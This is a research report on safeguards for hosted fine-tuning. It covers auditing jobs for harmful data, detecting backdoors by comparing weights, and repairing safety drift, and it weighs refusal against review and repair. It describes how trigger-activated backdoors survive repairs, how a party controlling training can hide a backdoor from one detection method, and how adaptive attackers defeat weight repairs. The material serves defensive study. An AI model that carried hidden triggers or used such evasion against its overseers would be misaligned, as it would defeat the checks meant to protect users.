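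The 58% and 59% figures can't be compared with the detection rates in the auditing study, because the agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, and every AuditBench model had something to find. For a gate, results on models with nothing to find matter just as much. Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate, with models often describing behaviours they didn't have, especially when the team attached the add-on to the original model. A provider could use these descriptions to choose further tests, but not to refuse a customer.

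*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) tests several comparison methods on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on. The best method subtracts the reference model's weights from the tuned model's and translates the main directions of change into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour. The researchers scored the lists by looking for a word they had chosen in advance, which a real auditor could not do, and they don't claim to have a complete detector.

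Someone who controls the training run can hide a backdoor from either the weight comparison or the activation and output comparisons, but neither evasion worked against both kinds. A hosted service is less exposed to these evasions than people who download tuned models from strangers. The provider runs the training, so a customer who only uploads data can't use them directly, and the provider has everything it needs to make both kinds of comparison.

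Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections turned out not to be. In one, a method that searches for the trigger had ranked it first or second in some of the backdoored models, but ranked it just as high in a control model, where the trigger did nothing. The method had found text the model had learned to recognise, whether or not that text caused harm.

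## Whether constraints and repairs hold when conditions change

Most results for training constraints and weight repairs come from the teams that invented them, who chose the models, data and settings. A provider needs to know how these methods perform on models the inventors never tried, or against customers trying to defeat them. The few independent tests found very different results for the three kinds of customer.

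### Innocent customers: SafeTune's comparison

The broadest comparison comes from SafeTune, the software library that Seth and colleagues used to measure drift after harmless training. For four of their drifted models, they separately tried adding a safety vector, repeating the customer's job from the reference model under a constraint (which they label SafeGrad/Vaccine), and unlearning, which trains the finished model to make a set of harmful answers less likely. The table shows average refusal rates on harmful requests.

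| Model and training data | Reference model | After fine-tuning | Safety vector | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The safety vector gave the best result after mild drift and the worst after severe drift. On the larger Llama, it added 19.2, 20.9 and 20.0 points, although the model had lost only 2.8 points after maths and over 28 after law or code. Similar gains are roughly what one would expect, since the vector is the same each time. On the smaller Llama, it added 54.4 points, more than four-fifths of what the model had lost, but the repaired model still failed to refuse almost a third of harmful requests.

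Constrained retraining had an easier task than the safety vector. It started from a model that refused 78.1% of harmful requests and had to keep that rate from falling, whereas the safety vector started from a model that refused only 13.6%. For this reason, Seth and colleagues warn against treating the results as a general ranking.

Nine of the twelve treated models refused more harmful requests than their reference models did. Adding the safety vector can push a model past its starting point because the team made the vector by giving the reference model extra safety training and recording how its weights changed. The higher scores could be a real improvement, since the reference models failed to refuse about a fifth of harmful requests. They could also reflect over-refusal, which Seth and colleagues measure separately but don't report alongside this comparison.

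A high refusal rate can be misleading. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to restore refusal in a damaged Qwen model by adjusting its internal state. The adjusted model refused 98% of harmful requests, almost the same as the original, but it also refused 66% of harmless ones, while the original had refused none.

Fine-tuning alone, without any repair, can also make a model refuse too often. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a case in which harmless training left a model refusing every harmful request in the test and raised its over-refusal score from 2.8 to 15.6. The paper's repair, which tries to remove only the random noise that training adds to the weights, corrected both changes. It is a rare example of a repair that reduces excessive refusals.

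### Methods that did not transfer

Many methods did much worse in SafeTune than in their own papers. Seth and colleagues found that seven constraints, including Lisa, Surgery, AsFT and the layer-freezing method SPPFT, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. The constraints also failed to carry over to other model families, where refusal stayed at 22% or below. Surgery had cut the harmful score by almost two-thirds in its own paper's tests on harmless data.

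Part of the difference may come from tuning, since a comparison of dozens of methods can't tune each one as carefully as its inventors did. But a provider with many models would have the same problem, so a method that works only after careful tuning is less useful to it.

Some methods also damaged the model's other abilities. SCRUB, which the library groups with the weight repairs, reduced accuracy on school maths to zero. Seth and colleagues noticed this only because they tested safety and skill together. Constrained retraining raised accuracy above the drifted model's, by 8.9 points on maths and 10.1 points on law questions.

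The strength of a repair can matter more than the choice of method. In the Llama-3.2-3B model the team had tuned on patients' conversations with doctors, adding the whole safety vector reduced the refusal rate to 13.5%. It also cut accuracy on a four-option medical exam from 50.6% to 20.7%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing. Adding a fifth of the vector raised HarmBench refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% and left accuracy at 50.0%.

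| Repair of the medical model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| One-fifth of the safety vector | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues' method | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |
| Reference model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues' method hardly helped on HarmBench and made the model worse on AdvBench. SafeMERGE, which repairs only selected layers, did best and took about four seconds. But it recovered only about half of the loss on HarmBench, so the model would still fail a gate that required the reference model's refusal rate.

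All of these results come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little. Seth and colleagues work for Lexsi Labs, which sells commercial licences for the library. That gives them no obvious reason to favour constraints over repairs, but their main conclusion, that a provider has to test each method on its own models, is also a good argument for using the library.

Testing whether a constraint prevents drift requires a model that drifts without it. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues studied SaLoRA, a constraint that keeps LoRA's changes at right angles to directions that matter for safety. A small Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before training. After training on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples, it refused 95% with ordinary LoRA and 99% with SaLoRA. Ordinary LoRA caused no drift for SaLoRA to prevent, so the result is weak evidence that SaLoRA protects innocent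 customers.

### Customers with contaminated data

Freezing layers worked well against a few harmful examples but failed abruptly as their number grew. To choose which layers to freeze, Lee and colleagues replaced a damaged model's internal state, one layer at a time, with the reference model's state for the same request. Replacing the state at an early layer had no effect, but replacing it at any layer from a certain depth onwards made the model refuse again. They then froze every layer up to that depth (the first 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the training.

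The test closest to a real customer's fine-tuning job used 100 examples and varied the share that was harmful. Across three runs, the reference model refused 92–96% of harmful requests, and a moderation model judged 4–5% of its answers unsafe.

| Harmful share of the data | Refusal rate, ordinary training | Refusal rate, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 8–16% |
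| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 64–86% |

The model still learned most of the task with its early layers frozen. At 5%, freezing the same number of final layers instead left refusal at only 2–6%, so the protection depended on which layers were frozen and not just on training fewer weights.

Every dataset in this test had 100 examples, so it isn't clear whether the share of harmful examples matters or their number. The number seems more likely, because in a separate test on purely harmful data, freezing worked with ten examples but failed with 25, which fits the collapse between five and 15 harmful examples in the table. If the number matters, freezing would probably fail on a file of 1,000 examples with the same 5% contamination, because 50 of them would be harmful.

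Data screening could make up for this weakness. If a provider used the moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested to delete flagged examples from that file, about four of the 50 harmful ones would remain, and freezing might then be enough to counter them. None of these studies tested the two methods together, but combining them is better than choosing one.

Li and colleagues found weaker protection from two other constraints on models with one to four billion weights. When 5% of 5,000 training examples were harmful, SaLoRA raised refusal from 4% to 16% on a Llama model and from 6% to 12% on a Qwen model. When 200 harmful examples were mixed into 2,000 film reviews, Lisa reduced the harmful score from about 89% to 78%. Accuracy was only 53% with or without Lisa, barely better than guessing whether a review is positive or negative. Li and colleagues consider the nearly unchanged accuracy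 a strength of Lisa, but with accuracy this low, the test shows little about how much the constraint would reduce performance on a customer's task.

Weight repair did better on contaminated data. Lee and colleagues used the fact that any table of weight changes is a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + s₃P₃ + …

Each P is one pattern, known as a singular direction, and s is its strength. The terms run from strongest to weakest, and the repair deletes only the first few. In nine runs with 5%, 15% or 35% harmful data, deleting the four strongest patterns restored the refusal rate to 98–100% without increasing over-refusal.

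The customer may not be happy with the result, however. Lee and colleagues looked for the smallest number of patterns they could delete and still repair each model, then measured how much of the customer's training survived. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they gave to good answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely the answers they wrote matched the wording of the good ones. A provider that checked only the first measure would think the repair had preserved almost all of the customer's training.

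The smallest number also varied between one, two and four, and none of the team's measurements of the weights predicted it, so a provider would have to try several repairs and test each resulting model.

### Malicious customers

Freezing layers failed to preserve refusals in all six models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on a dataset of 100 harmful examples. The models refused at least 91% of harmful requests before training and at most 3% afterwards. The team also froze the layers that SPPFT's inventors had recommended for four other models. Those models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests after training, no better overall than when the team froze the same number of layers elsewhere. SPPFT's inventors had tested their method on ordinary instructions and data with hidden triggers, not on openly harmful answers, so the new result doesn't contradict theirs.

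Lee and colleagues then looked for the layer at which they could restore refusal in the new models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had moved from layer 15 to 27 or 28. Training had weakened refusal by changing the layers that were still trainable, much as Wei and colleagues had suspected when they froze individual weights. Finding where a model's refusals come from is therefore not enough to protect them.

Freezing did have some effect that the refusal rate doesn't measure. About 30% of the protected models' answers contained no standard refusal phrase, but the moderation model still classified them as safe, compared with 7% without freezing. Many of these answers repeated the request and added a legal or ethical warning. With freezing, 23–63% of the OLMo-2-13B model's answers were unsafe, down from 89–95% after unrestricted training but still more than any provider would accept.

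The repair that deletes the strongest patterns did much better in its first tests. Deleting the two strongest restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on four models, while deleting two at random never raised it above 26%. But those models had been trained for three epochs, with LoRA add-ons on only four of the seven weight tables in each layer. When the team extended the add-ons to all seven tables in Llama-3.1-8B, the repair became less reliable as training went on.

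| Epochs | Refusal rate after repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 8 | 34% |

These changes were not designed to defeat the repair, so an ordinary setting such as the number of epochs could decide whether it works. This is a problem for the argument in *Antidote* that repairs should work whatever settings the customer chose. The repair failed completely against an adaptive attacker who knew about it, and refusal stayed at zero.

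A provider that knew a repair had failed could refuse the job instead. Lee and colleagues built a detector from 75 harmless fine-tuning jobs on the same Llama model, set to wrongly flag about 5% of them. It caught only three of 14 failed repairs, so a provider can't rely on such a detector. All three came from the adaptive attacker, while most of the 11 it missed came from ordinary training on harmful data.

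The same study also helps show whether Safe LoRA works mainly by cancelling the customer's training, as its results suggested it might. The team compared a version of Safe LoRA's projection with shrinking each weight change to the size the projection would have left it. Against two ordinary attacks, refusal recovered to 80–96% with the projection and to 28–78% with shrinking, so the direction of the projection matters. But the projection worked this well only when it removed more than four-fifths of the update's size, which would probably also remove much of what the customer wanted.

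### Defences against attacks from another stage

The survey by Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks they were not designed for. In two experiments, the team trained models to answer harmful requests when a hidden trigger was present, then tried to repair them with Antidote or Safe LoRA. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger, before and after repair. The team trained a separate set of models for each method, so the starting figures differ.

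| Model | Safety-trained beforehand | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | No | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion | No | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama Instruct, 3 billion | Yes | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | No | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen Instruct, 4 billion | Yes | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote clearly helped one model and made two worse. After the repair, the Llama model with three billion weights and no safety training also answered 88% of harmful requests without the trigger, up from 4%. Safe LoRA was more consistent and did little damage, but it left most of the triggered harm in the Llama models.

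The two Instruct models matter most for a hosted service, because a provider would normally start from a safety-trained model. Neither method did serious harm on these models. However, the Qwen model had hardly learned the hidden behaviour, so the Llama model is the only real test. At least 44% of triggered requests still succeeded on the Llama model after either repair.

BEAT, a runtime filter meant to detect requests that contain a trigger, did no better. Its inventors reported that it caught all such requests at a 5% false positive rate, but in the survey's test it caught at most 2% at the same rate. The inventors tested models about twice the size of the largest in the survey, and most of the survey's models lacked the reliable refusals that BEAT depends on.

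In the other two experiments, Safe LoRA and three forms of hardening gave almost no protection. These results are less relevant here because the attackers supplied their own add-on or changed the model's weights directly, which a customer who can only upload data cannot do.

The same caution applies to the largest test of hardened models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, and tried 40 combinations of training settings for each attack. On every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, with little loss of general ability. They cite an earlier review, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred. The attackers had full access to the weights,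 whereas a hosted provider can limit the training settings and the number of attempts. It can also add constraints and repairs, which the study did not test.

How long the attacker trains also affects the result. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tracked six defences, including Vaccine and Booster, through three epochs of training on 9,000 harmful examples, and argues that such defences erode as training continues. A hardened model that looks safe after brief training may therefore not stay safe if training continues. But a file of 9,000 openly harmful examples is the kind that data screening catches most easily.

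At least one defence reportedly lasts. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which hardens a model by simulating stronger attacks during safety training. The paper reports that PATCHER beat other defences on every model tested and held up with different shares of harmful data and against adaptive attackers. PATCHER's inventors ran these tests themselves, as the inventors of Surgery and Antidote did. The paper also suggests that training on general instructions may interfere with PATCHER's safeguards more than training on maths does, which matches the pattern of drift that Seth and colleagues found in undefended models.

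### What a repair may leave in place

A repaired model can pass a safety test while keeping the behaviour that the repair was meant to remove. Li and colleagues gave models with hidden triggers another round of safety training, using 50 refusals. On the Qwen Instruct model, the share of triggered requests that succeeded fell from 56% to 6%. On the Llama Instruct model, it rose from 82% to 88%. Without the trigger, neither model answered any of the harmful requests, before or after the extra training. A deployment gate that tested only requests without the trigger would therefore have given both models a perfect score before and after the repair, and the provider would not have learned that it had worked on one model and failed on the other.

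Something similar can happen without a trigger, as the loan model showed when its general refusal rate recovered but its discriminatory answers did not.

Unlearning gave the highest refusal rates after severe drift in SafeTune's comparison, but it may hide harmful abilities instead of removing them. Seth and colleagues cite earlier research in which a little fine-tuning brought back dangerous behaviour that a model had supposedly unlearned. This matters to providers that let customers fine-tune an already tuned model again. Seth and colleagues list the stability of repairs under repeated fine-tuning as an open question, so their 99.1% result applies only to the model immediately after repair.

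Research on ordinary safety training suggests that a later fine-tuning job could undo a repair even if the job's data were harmless. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave three models safety training and then trained them further on Alpaca. The share of answers rated harmful (at least 3 out of 5) rose from 0.06% to 75.4% for a Mistral model and from 7.6% to 48.5% for a Vicuna model. An almost perfect result immediately after safety training is therefore a very poor guide to how long the safety will last.

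They think the wording of refusals is partly to blame. Models often learn to answer many different harmful requests with the same short apology, and in their experiments a model learned a fixed refusal in much the same way as an unrelated fixed sentence. Both produced gradients more than seven times as large as those from natural answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request. The team thinks fixed refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they are so different from how the model usually writes.

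Safety training on natural explanations held up better than training on fixed refusals, but not well enough. In one test on Llama-3-8B, further training raised the share of harmful answers from 41.9% to 79.8% when the safety data used fixed refusals, and from 35.1% to 60.6% when it used explanations. The repair in *Safety at One Shot*, which retrains a model on a single short refusal, may therefore fade quickly if the customer trains the model again, although neither team tested this.

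A fair test of relapse also has to include a model that never had the repair. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studied a different problem, the tendency of models to follow cues in a prompt. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, its treated Gemma models had lost 19% to 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the original model follow cues more often, and once the researchers subtracted that increase, they could not distinguish the remaining loss from zero. Similarly, if a repaired model's refusal rate falls by 30 points after a later fine-tuning job, the model may be no more fragile than one that was never repaired, which might have lost 30 points as well.

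Two findings help explain why repairs can be quick but fragile. Lee and colleagues confirmed that damaged models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Raw models with no safety training could do this almost as well, so the ability probably comes from a model's original training on text rather than from its safeguards. This fits the work of Guo and colleagues, who traced the switch between refusing and complying largely to the model's final layer. Harmless training had made that layer's connection between recognising harm and refusing requests especially sensitive to small changes in the weights. A repair can restore the connection quickly, but if the connection remains as sensitive, the customer's next job could break it again, and the provider would have to repeat the repair and the test after every job.

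## What wrong refusals and failed repairs cost, and who pays

If a provider refuses a harmless job, an honest customer doesn't get a model and probably loses some time. If the provider repairs a model badly and serves it, the people who use the model get harmful answers or a worse product. To weigh these errors, a provider has to know how often each would happen, which depends on how many of the jobs it receives are harmful.

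### One flag in 19

The full auditor that Egler and colleagues tested had a detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate. If a provider used it to check 10,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful, it would flag five or six of the harmful jobs and miss the other four or five. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct.

If a share π of all jobs is harmful, and the check flags a share d of the harmful jobs and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are right is

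πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |

The false positive rate matters just as much, and the 1% figure comes from a single false alarm. The true rate could be 5%, in which case the auditor would flag about 500 harmless jobs in the second row, and only one flag in 90 would be right.

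Wrong flags may also affect the same customers repeatedly. If every harmless job had an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, a customer who ran 50 jobs a year would have about a 40% chance of at least one. But in the auditing study, the models trained on protein data and Kashmiri text tended to get high scores. The average rate could therefore be 1% even if a few customers with unusual data, such as a medical laboratory or a publisher working in a minority language, were wrongly flagged almost every time.

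### When to refuse, review or repair

Let p be the share of flags that are right, H the cost of serving a harmful model and R the cost of refusing a harmless job. Serving a flagged job costs pH on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)R, so refusing is better when

H / R > (1 − p) / p

If 10 in 10,000 jobs are harmful, the right-hand side is about 18. A provider that considers a harmful model a thousand times worse than a wrong refusal should therefore refuse every flagged job if it has no other option, even though about 18 in 19 refusals would be mistakes.

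The provider could instead have staff review the flagged jobs. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $1,000 and a review costs $100 (both figures are invented). Refusing all the flagged jobs would cost about $100,000 in wrong refusals, while reviewing them would cost about $10,600. If the reviewers were always right, review would remain cheaper until 90% of flags were correct. For this auditor, that would require about 14% of all jobs to be harmful.

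Reviewers make mistakes, and if they approved one in five of the harmful jobs they saw, about one more harmful model would reach users than under automatic refusal. Review would be worthwhile only if that model did less than about $80,000 of damage. A tutoring chatbot that explains shoplifting would probably do less damage than that, but a model that gives competent help with a weapon would not.

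Automatic refusal makes sense when flags are usually right, as with a file full of openly harmful text, or when the possible harm is extreme. Review makes more sense when an otherwise ordinary customer's job gets an ambiguous flag.

The case for repair depends instead on the share of models that have drifted, whatever the customer intended. Seth and colleagues trained 16 models on harmless data, and the refusal rates of 11 fell by more than 15 points. A deployment gate that blocked every model with a drop that large would have turned away 11 of 16 innocent customers. Those were small open models, and a commercial provider may see less drift. But if ordinary drift causes most failures at the gate, refusing every failed model would make the service unusable for many customers, so the provider should try a repair first.

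But repairing every model the auditor flags would be a mistake. In the example, the provider would edit about 100 models from harmless jobs, many of which might need no repair, to reach five or six harmful ones that a repair might not fix. It would do better to measure drift against the reference model, repair the models that have lost safety, and refuse those that still fail.

### What customers report

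Customers' posts on company forums show what a refusal is like, but not how common wrong refusals are. People whose fine-tuning jobs succeed have little reason to post, and readers can't inspect the training data to see whether a refusal was justified.

Several customers say they couldn't find out what was wrong with their files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer had checked every example with OpenAI's public moderation tool at a threshold of 0.001, and none exceeded it. Another replied that they had spent time and money perfecting a dataset, and OpenAI blocked it a month later. Cohen (2024) describes a similar problem at Microsoft in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. Cohen used OpenAI's tool to remove suspect conversations, but Microsoft still rejected the file for violence without identifying the lines responsible. The data included scenes from films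 and television, so Microsoft may have correctly detected violence that was harmless in context.

Some customers know what the problem is but can't remove it. Ayala's error message gave a count of 70 for violence, and the classifier needed those examples to learn to recognise violence.

A dataset can also pass safety tests and later fail them. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. When the model failed OpenAI's safety tests, the customer repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same dataset, settings and random seed, but the repeat failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs. This suggests the fault was in OpenAI's system rather than the data, though the customer did not report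 whether the job then passed.

The same announcement of a fix appears in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where customers described errors in the tests for hate, sexual content and illicit acts. One of them was training GPT-4.1 nano on data unrelated to those subjects. When a customer asked for details of the fix, the person who announced it had none, and another customer was still getting the error. The forum also lists a new thread about failures of the same test in May 2026.

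These failures take up time even when the data is fine. In the log from *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, OpenAI's system was still retrying its safety test 41 minutes after training had finished. Someone in the same thread pointed out that if customers try to fix a drifting model by adding harmful requests with refusals to their data, as OpenAI's advice might lead them to do, the initial screen may reject the file because of the requests.

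The largest sum in these reports is $500. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 reports that OpenAI failed a job for "harassment" although the data taught the model a small programming language and contained nothing negative. The customer had put up with earlier wrong flags because those jobs cost only about $5. OpenAI's automated support later explained that OpenAI had never charged the $500, because the job had failed. By then the customer had spent a week trying to run another job, which was stuck at the file check.

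Some complaints of this kind are mistaken. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, one customer put the rate of wrong flags at about 0.5%, or 100 images in 22,000, while another put it at almost 80%. The second customer's pictures showed industrial sites, but the customer later noticed that some accidentally included human faces. OpenAI's rules excluded faces, so at least some of those flags were correct. With a clearer error message, the customer would not have had to look for a technical fault.

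### Who pays when a job fails

Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either of its safety checks.

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* gives the example of a six-hour job that includes 20 minutes of safety checks on the data, four hours of training and 30 minutes of safety checks on the model. OpenAI charges $100 an hour for the training and nothing for the safety checks, so the customer pays $400. At the training rate, the 50 minutes of checks would have added about $83. The price is out of date because the example uses o4-mini, which OpenAI has scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page.

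If an error by OpenAI crashes a job, the customer doesn't pay for any lost training. The guide has no example of a model that finishes training and then fails the safety tests. The answer thomas11 received suggests that OpenAI doesn't charge in that case, but it came from a support chatbot and isn't a published rule.

If a customer cancels a job, however, OpenAI charges for the work done up to that point. Together AI, another company that hosts fine-tuning, does the same, according to its *Understanding refunds when canceling fine-tuning jobs*. A customer who notices a mistake in the data and stops the job halfway through training therefore pays for half of it, whereas one who lets the job run until Microsoft blocks the model pays nothing.

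When failed jobs are free, the provider pays for the computing and has a reason to find problems before training. In OpenAI's example, a file that fails screening has used 30 minutes of the system's time, and a model that fails the final test has used six hours. Wrong refusals would still cost the provider little. Jobs in the auditing study cost $120 on average, so 100 wrong refusals in 10,000 jobs would lose it about $12,000 out of $1.2 million. The customer could easily lose more, since no refund covers a delayed launch or the weeks spent preparing data. An adaptive attacker could also retry for free, so a provider may want to limit how often one customer can fail.

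A failed repair would shift more of the cost to the customer. Microsoft charges for training a model, for using it and for every hour it stays deployed, even if nobody uses it. If a repaired model passed the safety test but did the customer's task badly, the customer would pay all three charges until someone noticed. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has announced a repair service, so there are no rules for this case. The closest equivalent to Microsoft's present rule would be to cancel the training charge if the customer rejects the repaired model.

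The people who use the model have no such protection. If a tutoring chatbot can still give dangerous advice after a repair, the students bear the harm, even though they had no part in deciding to repair the model instead of refusing it.

### What each step costs to run

The figures below come from different systems and models, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Step | Reported time or cost | Customer data needed |
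|---|---|---|
| Data screening | 20 minutes in OpenAI's example | The whole dataset |
| Basic AI audit | About $1 and several minutes | The examples that the auditor opens |
| Standard safety test | 30 minutes in OpenAI's example | None |
| Constrained retraining | Hours | The whole dataset |
| Weight edit | 3 to 17 seconds, plus a new safety test | None for the edit itself |

The auditor with a 56.2% detection rate had more tools and cost more than the $1 audit, though Egler and colleagues don't give its price. Even at $5 an audit, checking all 10,000 jobs would cost $50,000, about 4% of what the customers paid for training.

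Seth and colleagues measured the weight edits on a model with three billion weights, and the edit that worked best on their medical model took four seconds. Testing the result takes much longer. Their full test set has about 4,000 harmful requests and 1,320 harmless ones that sound alarming. At ten answers a second, the test would take almost nine minutes, over a hundred times as long as the edit. A provider that tried five strengths of repair would need about 45 minutes of testing. That is still much less time than retraining, which takes hours, and the retrained model would need a safety test too.

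Given these figures, it makes sense to try a weight edit before constrained retraining, even if the edit is less likely to work. Suppose editing and testing a model takes 10 minutes and the edit works half the time, while retraining takes four hours and always works. Trying the edit first takes an average of 130 minutes (10 minutes, plus four hours in half the cases), compared with 240 for retraining every model. The edit is worth trying if it works more than about 4% of the time and the test reliably catches the failures.

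### What a repair does for the customer, and to the product

Repair can give an innocent customer a working model within minutes, and can also improve the product. When Seth and colleagues asked their drifted medical model how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, it kept repeating a stock sentence about regulations. After the repair, it refused directly, which a hospital would presumably prefer. But the improvement was not consistent across the team's 18 test questions.

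The argument against repair is that the customer gets a different model from the one the training produced. Repair can do severe damage. At full strength, it left the same team's medical model scoring below chance on an exam. A smaller loss could be worse in practice because it is harder to notice. If a repaired model refused 3% of a pharmacy's legitimate dosing questions, a test of harmful requests would not reveal it, and a general test of over-refusal might not include similar questions.

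Some customers need the behaviour that a repair is designed to suppress. A classifier like Ayala's, for example, has to label violent text. If a repair made the model more likely to refuse, it might respond to some of that text with an apology instead of a label, which would be as useless to the customer as a blocked job. In such cases, a human review of the customer's purpose would help more than any change to the weights.

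A customer that has already tested its model would also have to repeat those tests after a repair. This might take an afternoon for a company with a film-review classifier, but a hospital that needs clinicians to approve each version could wait much longer. The provider should therefore tell customers about a repair and let them choose between accepting the repaired model and submitting new data. It can't offer the unrepaired model, because that model failed the safety test.

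The same limit applies if the repair goes wrong after launch. SafeTune stores each repaired model as a numbered version, releases it only if it meets set safety thresholds, and can roll back to an earlier version. Rolling back helps a customer who has an older model that passed. On a first job, the only earlier version may be the one that failed, so the customer would have to go back to the reference model.

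### The privacy cost of looking more closely

Closer checks of a customer's data tend to find more problems, but the data may include patients' letters or company secrets. Microsoft limits the exposure by running its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's service. It doesn't store the training data for these evaluations, so staff have less evidence to review if a customer later disputes the verdict.

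An AI auditor needs wider access. In the study by Egler and colleagues, the model that summarised the dataset had instructions to copy suspicious examples in full. The models under test came from OpenAI, while the auditor and the summariser were versions of Anthropic's Claude. This did no harm with research datasets, but a provider that used another company's model to audit customers' data would be sending the data to that company. The provider could avoid this by using its own model as the auditor, but that auditor might share the tuned model's blind spots.

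Human review also exposes customers' data to the provider's staff. When the customer with the industrial photographs asked for help, the apparent OpenAI employee found the file and offered to identify the rejected examples by number, in public or in private. If staff reviewed every flagged job without being asked, they would read data from about 100 harmless jobs to find five or six harmful ones. Halving the false positive rate would therefore protect privacy as well as save money.

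Many weight edits have the advantage of needing only the tuned model and one or two versions of the reference model. Constrained retraining needs the customer's dataset a second time, so the provider has to keep it until the model passes. But even after a weight edit, someone has to test the model on examples of the customer's task to find out whether the repair has made it worse at that task. The provider must either use the customer's data for this or rely on the customer to run the test.
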